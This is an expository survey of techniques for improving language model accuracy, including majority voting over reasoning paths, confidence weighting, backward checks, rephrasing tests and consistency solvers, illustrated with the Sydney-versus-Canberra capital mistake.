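Because the text of a path changes the probabilities of the answers that can follow it, an answer's overall probability after reasoning is a sum over all possible paths:

P(answer | question) = Σ over paths r of P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Suppose half the paths recall nothing useful and answer Canberra or Sydney as before. The other half recall the hundred-mile rule, but not which city the government chose:

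| | Paths without the rule | Paths with the rule | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Brisbane | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Canberra is no more likely than before, but it now leads because some of Sydney's votes have moved to other cities. In this example, Canberra leads once more than a third of the paths include the rule. Reasoning can therefore help the vote reach the right answer even when it doesn't make individual paths more accurate.

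Sampling reasoning paths can't help if the model never learned a fact that counts against Sydney, or recalls one too rarely. In *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) trained small models on chains of linked facts, such as which countries border each other and which region each is in, then asked for facts that the training text didn't state. The probabilities the models gave these facts resembled a weighted sum over the chains connecting the two names in each fact, with some kinds of link weighted more than others. The researchers describe this as only one of many possible explanations. If it is roughly right, a model with many links from Australia to Sydney and few to Canberra could still favour Sydney after reasoning.

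Althoubi tested how reasoning affects voting, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters that can run with reasoning on or off. Each model's parameters are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode.

Reasoning made many more questions safe for voting. On average across the tests, the share of questions with fewer than half the answers right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. But the remaining mistakes became more alike. Althoubi measured this with a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers drawn from the same question match:

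collision index = Σ over wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

Here *n* is the number of wrong paths and nₐ the number that give the wrong answer *a*. If five paths are wrong and four of them give Sydney, the index is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. If they divide two, two and one, it is 0.2. These are some of the averages for the larger model:

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
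| MATH-500 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, ten options) | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons between the modes. This could be partly because reasoning leaves only the hardest questions unsolved, and mistakes on those may be more uniform. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions that each mode got wrong at least twice. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

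### Weighting votes by path probability

A plain vote ignores how probable each path is. *Compare to Correct* (2026) describes several alternatives with one general rule, in which each path contributes a weight instead of a full vote:

score(a) = Σ over paths i that end in a of hᵢ × pᵢ

The number pᵢ measures confidence in path *i*, and hᵢ is zero if the method discards that path. Setting every hᵢ and pᵢ to 1 gives a plain vote.

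Wang and colleagues had already tried weighting each path by the probability of its text. On GSM8K, this lowered PaLM's accuracy from 74.4 percent with a plain vote to 59.9 percent, perhaps because raw probability favours short paths. After they adjusted for length, accuracy was 74.1 percent. The adjusted probabilities differed little from one path to another.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, offer a theory of when path probabilities should help. They treat an answer's share of the votes as an estimate of the model's probability for it, *p*. They then compare the estimate with a target of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average squared error has two parts:

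average of (estimate − target)² = average of (estimate − p)² + (p − target)²

The term containing the estimate and *p* is the *estimation error*, which comes from sampling too few paths. For a plain vote, it equals p(1 − p)/N. The term containing *p* and the target is the *model error*, which sampling more paths can't reduce. When *p* is 0.4 for Canberra, the estimation error is 0.022 for 11 paths and 0.002 for 101, while the model error is 0.36 in both cases.

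These errors are in the estimate for a single answer and don't determine which answer wins the vote. The errors for Canberra are the same whether the wrong paths split among three cities or all lead to Sydney.

Zhou and colleagues' method, RPC, aims to reduce the estimation error with two techniques. The first, *perplexity consistency*, adds up the probabilities of the distinct sampled paths that lead to an answer:

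score(a) = Σ over distinct sampled paths r that end in a of P(r | question)

If only one path leads to an answer and its probability is 0.3, sampling that path once gives the exact figure, while a plain vote would need many samples to estimate it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimation error can fall exponentially with the number of samples, but the benefit shrinks when each path is improbable. If Canberra's probability of 0.4 is split equally among four paths, each has about a 1 percent chance of not appearing in 41 samples, compared with 98 percent if it is split among a thousand. Long reasoning texts seldom repeat word for word, so a thousand paths is probably closer to practice than four.

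The second technique, *reasoning pruning*, removes improbable paths. For each question, a program divides the paths into a high-probability and a low-probability group by fitting two statistical distributions to their probabilities. It discards paths that more likely belong to the low group, unless their probability is above the average. These are the results for InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, a small model specialised in mathematics:

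| Test | Plain vote | RPC | Paths for plain vote's best result | Paths for RPC to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.6% | 52.0% | 64 | 32 |
| MathOdyssey | 28.3% | 31.6% | 112 | 32 |
| OlympiadBench | 11.1% | 11.1% | 128 | 64 |
| AIME | 9.4% | 9.7% | 128 | 48 |

RPC needed at most half as many paths, but raised accuracy by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. With DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, it gained less than 0.6 points on every test.

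Pruning could make a popular wrong answer harder to reject. If a model rarely generates the rule about Sydney, paths that use that rule may be improbable, and pruning could remove them. Zhou and colleagues prove that pruning is likely to work well if the cutoff equals the model's probability for the right answer, but a user with a new question doesn't know that probability.

### Weighting votes by confidence

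A model can also judge each path after writing it. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CISC, which uses these judgments to weight the votes. In the most successful version, the model is prompted to rate its answer as 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the probability of the token "1" becomes the path's confidence. A softmax with an adjustable temperature turns the confidences into weights. A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, as in a plain vote, while a temperature near zero gives almost all the weight to the most confident path.

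Across nine models and four tests, CISC with 10 paths was as accurate as a plain vote with 18.6 paths on average. When both used 10 paths, CISC's accuracy was 1.1 percent higher in relative terms, so it mostly saved computation.

Weighting votes by confidence helps only if the confidence scores distinguish right from wrong answers to the *same* question. A model might give 95 percent confidence to every answer on easy questions and 5 percent to every answer on hard ones. Its confidence could then match its accuracy perfectly without changing the result of any vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore compared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. CISC's best confidence measure was higher for the right answer in 62.3 percent of pairs, while guessing would give 50 percent. When the model rated its confidence by printing 0 or 1, the figure was 52.2 percent, although this rating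 matched overall accuracy best by one standard measure.

With Canberra at 0.4 and Sydney at 0.6, Canberra wins a large weighted vote only if its paths have on average more than 1.5 times the weight of Sydney's. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) look for a stronger signal by cutting each path three-quarters of the way through and having the model write the rest again. If both versions give the same answer, that answer gets full weight. If the answers differ, each gets a smaller weight, such as one-eighth.

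Let r_C be the chance that a right answer reappears and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. With two possible answers and enough paths, the weighted vote is right if:

p > r_W ÷ (r_C + r_W)

On difficult science problems, right answers from GPT-OSS-120B reappeared 66.0 percent of the time and wrong ones 22.3 percent. At those rates, the right answer needs a probability of about 0.25 to win, so Canberra would win at 0.4. For the smaller Nemotron2-9B, the rates were 45.0 and 37.5 percent, which raises the threshold to 0.45, so Sydney would win.

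Those rates are averages over science problems and may not apply to famous wrong answers. If a path has already reached the answer Sydney when the program cuts it, the rewritten ending will probably give the same answer. Across 20 combinations of model and test, Iwase and colleagues' method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens to get nearly all the benefit of a plain vote. It needed more tokens than a plain vote for one model on AIME 2025, where a single path was already right about 90 percent of the time.

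*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discards low-confidence reasoning paths, either while the model generates them or afterward. With 512 paths, the method reached up to 99.9 percent accuracy on AIME 2025 and used up to 84.7 percent fewer tokens than running every path to the end.

Althoubi compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with a plain vote, using eight models and five tests, and got less encouraging results. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5 percent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 percent of cases.

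This doesn't rule out the gains that Taubenfeld and colleagues found, which were small and came from much larger sets of questions. Althoubi also used only eight paths and didn't test filtering. But the experiments give a reason to expect results to vary by model. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a higher probability for the answer tokens was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off, but of a wrong answer with reasoning on. A model that has already reasoned its way to an answer may assign it a high probability whether or not the reasoning is sound.

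### Reusing the start of earlier paths

Zhu and colleagues' path-consistency method also aims to save computation. In their main setup, the model writes 20 paths in groups of five. The first five start from scratch. If their answers agree strongly enough, the program takes the first step from paths that reached the most common answer, and each path in the next group continues from one of those steps. Later groups reuse two steps and then three, so the model has less to write each time.

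In one example, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white, and the model must find the total. After three rounds, the reused text already includes the calculation 1 + 2 = 3, so the model only has to write the final sentence.

On GSM8K, Llama3-8B ran up to 28.9 percent faster and wrote 24 percent fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 64.1 to 66.6 percent. Results on other tests were mixed. At the same setting, accuracy rose from 54 to 58 percent on a task about tracking shuffled objects but fell from 76.0 to 71.2 percent on a commonsense test called Ruin Names.

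Reuse makes the paths less independent. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one right and one wrong answer, in which a vote halfway through decides which opening to reuse. They argue that accuracy shouldn't suffer if this vote is right at least half the time. The effect is easy to see with 11 paths before the choice and 11 after it. Suppose that a good opening raises the probability of the right answer by 0.2 and a bad one lowers it by 0.2:

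| Initial probability of the right answer | Vote of 11 fresh paths is right | Vote of 11 paths with a reused opening is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 19% |

Reusing the opening of a reasoning path strengthens whichever answer is ahead. Requiring strong agreement before reuse gives some protection against accidental majorities, but five paths that all give the answer Sydney would easily meet that requirement.

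*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the cost of lost independence for a group of equally accurate models voting between two answers. However many models vote, the error rate can't fall below:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ÷ √ρ)

Here α is the accuracy of each voter, which is above one half, and ρ measures how strongly their errors are correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time and ρ is 0.25, the vote would still be wrong about 15 percent of the time with an unlimited number of voters. If the errors were independent, the error rate would approach zero as voters were added. Paths that share an opening could have a similar limit, because a mistake in the opening affects all of them.

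*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) shares even more text between paths. It branches 32 paths from a single opening of 2,048 tokens, then takes a majority vote on their answers. This also shortens the running time, but all 32 votes depend on the same opening.

A program can instead save computation by stopping the sampling once one answer has a clear lead, which keeps the paths independent. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K, this approach used an average of 21.5 paths rather than 40, and 41.7 percent fewer tokens. Accuracy was 67.2 percent, down from 68.4 percent with the full vote.

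## Testing a candidate backwards and against other facts

A vote counts how many paths end at Sydney, but it doesn't test what would follow if Sydney were the capital. A *backward check* assumes that a candidate answer is true and tests whether the model can recover the question's facts from it, much as a pupil checks 15 − 7 = 8 by adding 8 and 7.

### Hiding a number and working back to it

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, tried this on models from the GPT-3 family. Their method has four steps:

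1. Sample five candidate answers, each with its reasoning path.
2. Rewrite the question and each candidate as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam".
3. Replace one number in the question with X, add the statement and ask the model for X ten times.
4. Do the same for every other number, and return the candidate that recovers the hidden numbers most often.

The candidates in the apple example are 18 and 2. The model recovers the hidden number once when it starts from 18 and four times when it starts from 2, so the method returns 2.

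The method hides each number in turn because some numbers have no bearing on the answer. In another example, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, at $13 an hour, and the question is how much she earned over the weekend. The right answer is $169, but nobody could work out her Friday hours from it. For questions without numbers, Weng and colleagues had the model judge whether the candidate fits the facts in the question.

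These are some of the results for code-davinci-002, with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | One path | Backward check | Vote | Vote, then backward check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 60.8% | 65.1% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 75.9% | 77.0% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 81.5% |

The check improves on a single reasoning path but takes far more computation, so voting is the fairer comparison. The check barely improves on voting.

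Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, got better results from backward checking by giving it equal weight with the vote. Their example problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Of 40 paths, 24 answer 23 and 16 give the right answer, 21. The wrong answer is the middle number, which a path gets if it divides 69 by 3 and stops.

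The program then replaces 69 with *x* and asks for *x*, given each candidate. Starting from 21, all ten backward paths reach 69. Starting from 23, all ten reach 75, the sum of 23, 25 and 27. The score for a candidate *a* is:

score(a) = √(a's share of the votes × a's share of the successful backward paths)

For 21 this gives √(0.4 × 1) = 0.63, and for 23 it gives almost zero, so the method rejects 23 even though it had 60 percent of the votes.

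The backward check works here because the backward paths don't repeat the original mistake. If the model again took the answer to be the middle number, it would multiply 23 by 3, get 69 and accept the wrong candidate. It would also reject the right one, since 21 × 3 is 63. Wrong candidates often pass, though. Across six arithmetic tests, models recovered a hidden number only about twice as often from a right candidate as from a wrong one.

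Jiang and colleagues also retested the earlier method. These are average accuracies over the six tests:

| Model | Vote | Weng and colleagues' check | Backward paths alone | Vote and backward paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 83.2% | 78.3% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.0% | 83.1% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 91.5% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

The earlier check did worse than a plain vote on all three models, possibly because the model sometimes makes mistakes when it rewrites the question as a statement. Jiang and colleagues replaced that step with one fixed sentence. They ran each experiment only once, so the gain of 0.3 points for GPT-4 could be chance.

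Voting with GPT-3.5-Turbo failed on 505 questions. On 211 of them, no path had reached the right answer, so a backward check could not have selected it. The combined method cut the other 294 failures to 240, a real improvement that still left most of the popular wrong answers in place.

### Why Sydney passes

A backward check on the capital of Australia would hide the country and ask which country has Sydney as its capital. A weak model will probably answer Australia. It will also answer Australia if the question names Canberra, or Melbourne. In the sum of odd numbers, a different answer leads back to a different total, but every Australian city leads back to Australia. The check could reject Toronto and would leave all the serious candidates standing. (A model could object that Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, but a model that knew this much would probably not need the check.)

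Hiding a different fact might work better, but someone has to choose which one. Jiang and colleagues say that finding the right words to hide is harder outside mathematics, and they tested only two such tasks. One was to join the last letters of a list of names, so "Whitney Erika Tj Benito" gives "yajo". The backward question hides "Erika" and offers a choice between that name and "Dqhjz", a scrambled version. A candidate answer whose second letter is "a" points to "Erika". Checking candidates this way raised accuracy to 82.4 percent, from 81.2 percent with a vote. This task is a calculation with letters, so it reverses almost as neatly as arithmetic.

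Right answers can also fail when the question is reversed. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues on models that learn "A is B" without learning "B is A". A model that can name the capital of a small country might therefore fail to name the country when given the capital. A failed reversal may show only that the model has seldom read the fact in that order.

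### Asking in other words

Rephrasing a question can expose a mistake that the model repeats every time it answers the original wording. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that was wrong all three times it was asked whether 3691, a prime number, is prime. Two replies listed 7 and 13 as divisors, and the third listed 7 and 19. The model answered correctly when asked whether the number's only factors are itself and one.

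One method has the model write ten versions of a question, check that each means the same as the original, and answer them all. A program then counts how many of the new answers disagree with the first one. It compares each answer together with its question, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another.

The results below are for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each figure is the chance that a wrong answer looks more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would give 50 percent.

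| Test | Same question repeated | Question rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 65.9% | 99.4% |
| US senators | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| HotpotQA | 74.2% | 81.3% |
| Natural Questions | 70.5% | 77.2% |

The first two rows look better than they should. Every number in the first test is prime, and the researchers wrote the wrong answer, "no", themselves. A model could get a perfect score by calling every number prime when it answers the rephrased questions, even if it couldn't factor anything. The senator questions have the same design, except that "no" is always right. In the last two tests the model produced the wrong answers itself, so the gain of about 7 points there is a better guide to how well the method works.

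A question about Australia's seat of government might lead a model to Canberra by bringing up text about Parliament. But if the model links Sydney with Australia under any wording, it will answer Sydney to all ten versions of the question.

Negating a statement is a stricter test than rewording it. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 labeled as true both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero. They call a statement *logically integral* if the model gives opposite answers for the statement and its negation. The models that learned the invented capital Copperton from direct statements would probably fail this test, since they assigned "Copperton" nearly as high a probability after "is not" as after "is". Passing the test doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model can accept the false statement "Sydney is the capital of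 Australia" and consistently reject "Sydney is not the capital of Australia".

### The same model as answerer and judge

Another way to vary the question is to turn the answer into a yes/no question. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) first defines a model as consistent if it approves the answer it has just given. Under this definition, a model that approved everything would count as perfectly consistent. The paper calls the definition naive and adds randomness to one of the two questions.

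A yes/no question is useful as a check only if the model can judge answers it can't reliably produce. Davidson and colleagues tested this by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

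Commercial models show a similar gap. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time. It accepted 80 percent of right scores and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and the model judges each claim separately:

| Verdict | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
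| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Accepts neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

When the model accepts exactly one score, that score is right about 97 percent of the time. This is much more accurate than asking for the score directly, but the model gives no usable verdict in 27 percent of disputes.

The calculation assumes that the two verdicts are independent, and its result depends on how tempting the wrong score is. In a test on American music charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were better at rejecting a random wrong song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later. Sydney, like the song from the neighbouring week, has a real connection to the question, and a model that rejects 88 percent of altered basketball scores may do much worse with wrong answers of this kind.

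Changed facts are a particular problem. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in the training sentences, the models gave the new answer but still approved the old one as well. The new sentences didn't include any statement that the old answer was no longer true. A model that first learned that Nigeria's capital is Lagos and later that it is Abuja could therefore approve both. In the commercial models, more reasoning didn't close the gap between producing and judging answers, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong claims.

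The model that answers best isn't always the best judge of answers. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found that o3 was a stronger judge than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was better at answering.

### Comparing a verdict with a probability

A judge's verdict can also differ from the probability of an answer for an innocent reason. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good judge should accept both, but a model asked for an example will nearly always say helium. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out how the two should be related for an ideally rational speaker:

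P(y is right) ÷ P(y is wrong) = *r* × P(y | asked for a right answer) ÷ P(y | asked for a wrong answer)

The factor *r* compares how readily the speaker says *y* in two cases: when *y* is wrong and a wrong answer is wanted, and when *y* is right and a right answer is wanted. Nobody can measure *r* for a real model, so the researchers assume it is close to 1.

This resembles Holtzman and colleagues' correction, but it replaces the neutral phrase with a request for a wrong answer. A request for a city that is *not* Australia's capital mentions Australia, which the neutral phrase does not, so it can also correct for Sydney's connection with the country.

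Suppose that two models each give Sydney a probability of 0.80 and Canberra 0.04 when asked for the capital. Here are invented probabilities for the request for a wrong answer:

| | Model A, wrong answer | Model A, ratio | Model B, wrong answer | Model B, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Canberra | 0.01 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

Model A has learned enough to give Sydney as a mistake, so the correction makes Canberra its top answer. Model B gives Canberra as the mistake, so the correction makes its error worse. The method can therefore recover a correct answer that ranks below a more famous name, but only if the model has already learned that answer.

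Without any retraining, this correction raised the chance that Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, ranked a member of a category above a non-member from 66.9 to 81.2 percent. On a test of following detailed instructions, the chance that a right answer outranked a wrong one rose only from 57.5 to 64.5 percent, while dividing by the answer's probability when no question is given reached 81.0 percent.

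Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models so that the models' corrected probabilities ranked answers in the same order as the models' verdicts. On the instruction test, training raised the chance of ranking a right answer first from 78.2 to 85.1 percent, with the second correction applied both before and after. The models' accuracy as judges didn't fall. The experiments used fixed lists of answers, so they don't show whether the trained models write better answers themselves. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to check their own answers did make the reasoning they write more reliable and more efficient.

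### Arguments for each candidate

Yes/no questions show whether a model accepts Sydney as an answer, but not what else it would then have to accept. A group at the Allen Institute for AI built a system to make those other statements explicit. In both that system and its successor, a model believes a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true.

The system, called Entailer, takes each candidate answer and has a model with 11 billion parameters write premises that would imply it. The same model then rates each premise, and the step from the premises to the conclusion, from 0 to 1. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, multiply these ratings:

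argument score = rating of premise 1 × rating of premise 2 × … × rating of the step

In one example from Entailer, the model gives an uncertain rating to the claim that a suit of armour conducts electricity, but high ratings to the premises that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. If, for illustration, the premises are rated 0.98 and 0.99 and the step from them to the conclusion is rated 0.97, the argument scores 0.94. Entailer can also search for arguments supporting each premise, and it returns the candidate with the highest-scoring argument.

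The arguments didn't make the answers more accurate. Entailer got 75.2 percent right on OpenBookQA, the same share as the model got when it rated the candidates directly. But people judged that more than 70 percent of the arguments clearly showed how the conclusion followed, compared with 34 percent of explanations from an older system.

Tafjord and colleagues also examined 51 questions where the argument led to a wrong answer although the direct rating was right. A third of these errors came from false premises, nearly half from bad reasoning, and the rest from problems with the questions. In one case, the model concluded that seeds are often found inside a strawberry because seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit. Both premises are reasonable, but strawberries are an exception.

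Entailer scores each candidate's argument separately, so a good argument for Canberra doesn't lower Sydney's score. Jung and colleagues' maieutic prompting collects arguments on both sides of a claim. It has the model continue the claim once with "True, because" and once with "False, because". If the claim is that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*, the model might continue "False, because" with "he is a character in *Star Trek*". The method then treats each explanation as a new claim and prompts the model for reasons for and against it. It drops branches that don't end in a logically integral statement.

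Each statement at the end of a branch gets a weight:

weight = (P(true | statement) − P(true | negation)) ÷ (P(true | statement) + P(true | negation))

If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that a statement is true and 0.2 that its negation is true, the statement's weight is (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.64. The links between statements also have weights. A program called a MAX-SAT solver then labels each statement true or false to maximize the total weight of the satisfied statements and links.

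These are the results for an early GPT-3 model on three sets of true-or-false questions:

| Test | Direct answer | Vote | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1% | 61.4% | 72.5% |
| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| CREAK | 60.3% | 70.5% | 85.2% |

The vote used 20 explanations per question, while maieutic prompting used at most 18, so the gain didn't come from generating more text. Part of it came from a second, smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, which Jung and colleagues used to decide which statements conflict. When they used GPT-3's own probabilities instead, accuracy on Com2Sense fell to 65.6 percent, so more than half of the lead over voting on that test depended on the second model.

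### Finding the least contradictory set

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2023) extends Entailer into a system called REFLEX, which weighs all the candidates together. One question in the paper is whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. The model labels both candidates true, with more confidence in the spider. REFLEX then prompts it for reasons. For the giraffe, the model's reasons are that mammals give live birth and a giraffe is a mammal. For the spider, they are that rodents give live birth and a spider is a rodent. But the model also labels as true the statement that spiders don't give live birth, which contradicts its first label for the spider. REFLEX resolves the contradiction by changing that first label to false, which leaves the giraffe as the answer.

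REFLEX stores the statements and rules in a network, with more than 350 statements per question on average. Changing the model's verdict on a statement costs as much as the model's confidence in that verdict. Breaking a rule has a cost too. At least one candidate must be true, and accepting more than one carries a penalty. A solver looks for the set of verdicts with the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum of costs of changed verdicts + sum of costs of broken rules

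Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of rules with believed premises whose conclusions the model also believes:

| Test | Consistency, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

The rise in consistency is expected, because the solver removes contradictions. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the solver's changes introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

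The researchers read 50 of the wrong answers from EntailmentBank. In about 30 percent, the network lacked a rule it needed. For example, on a question about which loss a human can't survive, REFLEX chose a lung over the liver because the network didn't include the fact that a person can live with one lung. In another 30 percent, a false belief was too strong for the solver to overturn. About 10 percent involved a bad rule, such as the inference that spiders catch prey with trickery because some animals do.

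### Canberra and Amsterdam

A small network of this kind can reject Sydney. Suppose that a model believes the following, with invented confidences as the costs:

| Statement or rule | Model's verdict | Cost of changing or breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | True | 0.4 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | False | 0.2 |
| Parliament House stands in Canberra | True | 0.9 |
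| A national parliament normally sits in the capital | True | 0.9 |
| If the two statements above are true, Canberra is the capital | Rule | 0.7 |
| A country has no more than one capital | Rule | 1.0 |

The verdicts conflict, because the model accepts both premises of the first rule and denies its conclusion. The solver has several ways to remove the conflict:

| Repair | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Break the rule about parliament and keep Sydney | 0.7 |
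| Deny either premise and keep Sydney | 0.9 |
| Accept both cities as capitals | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 |
| Reject Sydney and accept Canberra | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

The last repair requires the least change, so the solver returns Canberra. The location of the parliament was enough to reach this answer, so no path had to include the fact that Canberra is the capital.

The solver rejects Sydney by only a small margin. If the model's confidence in Sydney were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the penalty for replacing it would be 0.8, and the solver would break the rule about parliament instead. The model could also write a rule that favours Sydney, for instance that the largest city is the capital, based on the same association that produced the wrong answer. If breaking that rule carried a penalty of 0.5, the total penalty for replacing Sydney would be 1.1 even at the original confidence, and the solver would keep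 Sydney.

Suppose a model correctly answers that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands. The Dutch parliament sits in The Hague. If the model has the same confidences as before, with Amsterdam in place of Sydney and The Hague in place of Canberra, the penalties are also the same. The solver rejects Amsterdam at a penalty of 0.6 and wrongly returns The Hague. Every statement about the parliament is true, including the one that parliaments normally sit in the capital. The mistake is applying that generalisation to an exception, as in the strawberry example.

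Lowering the penalty for breaking the rule about parliament to 0.5 would prevent Amsterdam from being rejected, but it would do the same for Sydney. The two cases differ because the Dutch constitution calls Amsterdam the capital. If the model recalls this with a confidence of 0.8, and a strong rule links it to the answer, rejecting Amsterdam also means denying this fact, and the penalty rises to 1.4. The repair with the lowest penalty is then to break the rule about parliament, at 0.7, which leaves Amsterdam as the capital and The Hague as the seat of parliament.

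For Australia, the constitution's hundred-mile requirement is likewise a better rule than the one about parliament, because it excludes Sydney outright without relying on what is normal. A solver can use either rule only if the model writes it into the network, and a model that has only learned to associate Sydney with Australia may never do so.

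## Checking the reasoning steps as well as the answers

A vote over sampled reasoning paths counts only their final answers. Comparing the statements that lead to those answers can expose a mistake that the vote misses, because paths with the same answer may contradict each other on the facts behind it.

### Four votes for the wrong nationality

*Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from HotpotQA that asks for the nationality of the actor who played a Russian hostage taker in *Hostage for a Day*. GPT-4 answered "American" on four reasoning paths and "Canadian", the correct answer, on the fifth. There was no sign of the error in the four-to-one vote, but the paths contradicted one another about the actor.

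If a model has learned who the actor is, every path should name the same person. Otherwise, each path may give a different name, and if most of those names belong to Americans, most paths still agree on the nationality. Similarly, a model that only associates Sydney with Australia could answer Sydney on every path but give a different made-up story each time about how the government chose it.

Xu and colleagues measure such conflicts with a second, smaller model that estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. For two paths A and B:

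agreement(A, B) = min over sentences b in B of [max over sentences a in A of (P(a supports b) − P(a contradicts b))]

For each sentence in B, the program finds the sentence in A that supports it best, then keeps the worst of these results. If the sentences in B score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7, the agreement is −0.7, so a single contradicted sentence is enough to make it low. The program averages the agreement over all pairs of paths, in both orders, and combines it with the vote:

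score = ½ × (2 × votes for the winner ÷ number of paths − 1 + average agreement)

The program rejects the answer if the score is below zero. Four votes out of five contribute 0.6 to the score, so the program rejects "American" if the average agreement is below −0.6.

If all five paths gave the same answer, the vote's part of the score would be 1. Agreement can't fall below −1, so the score couldn't fall below zero. On open questions, the method can therefore overturn a split vote but not a unanimous one. Five paths that all answered "Sydney" would pass, even if they badly contradicted one another. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, Xu and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.4, so the program can reject a unanimous answer if the average agreement is below −0.2.

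### What the step comparison added

The researchers tested the score on about 38,300 voted answers to questions from eight datasets. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of wrong answers that a check rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct. The step comparison raised F1 by an average of 5.1 points over counting votes alone. For GPT-4 on HotpotQA, F1 rose from 64.0 to 70.3 percent.

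F1 can make a check that rejects many answers look better than it is. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4's vote was right on only 37.7 percent of HotpotQA questions. At that rate, a program that rejected every answer would have an F1 of about 77 percent. The area under the precision–recall curve is a fairer measure, since it doesn't depend on where the threshold is. It rose by about three points on average, which is smaller than the gain in F1 but more trustworthy.

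Some of the improvement also came from comparing the final answers a second time, because each path's text included its answer. When Xu and colleagues compared only the reasoning, GPT-4's F1 on HotpotQA fell to 63.4 percent, about the same as for the vote alone. On 2WikiMultihop, a similar set of questions, F1 was 42.7 percent for the vote alone, 50.2 percent for comparing only the reasoning, and 57.1 percent for the full method.

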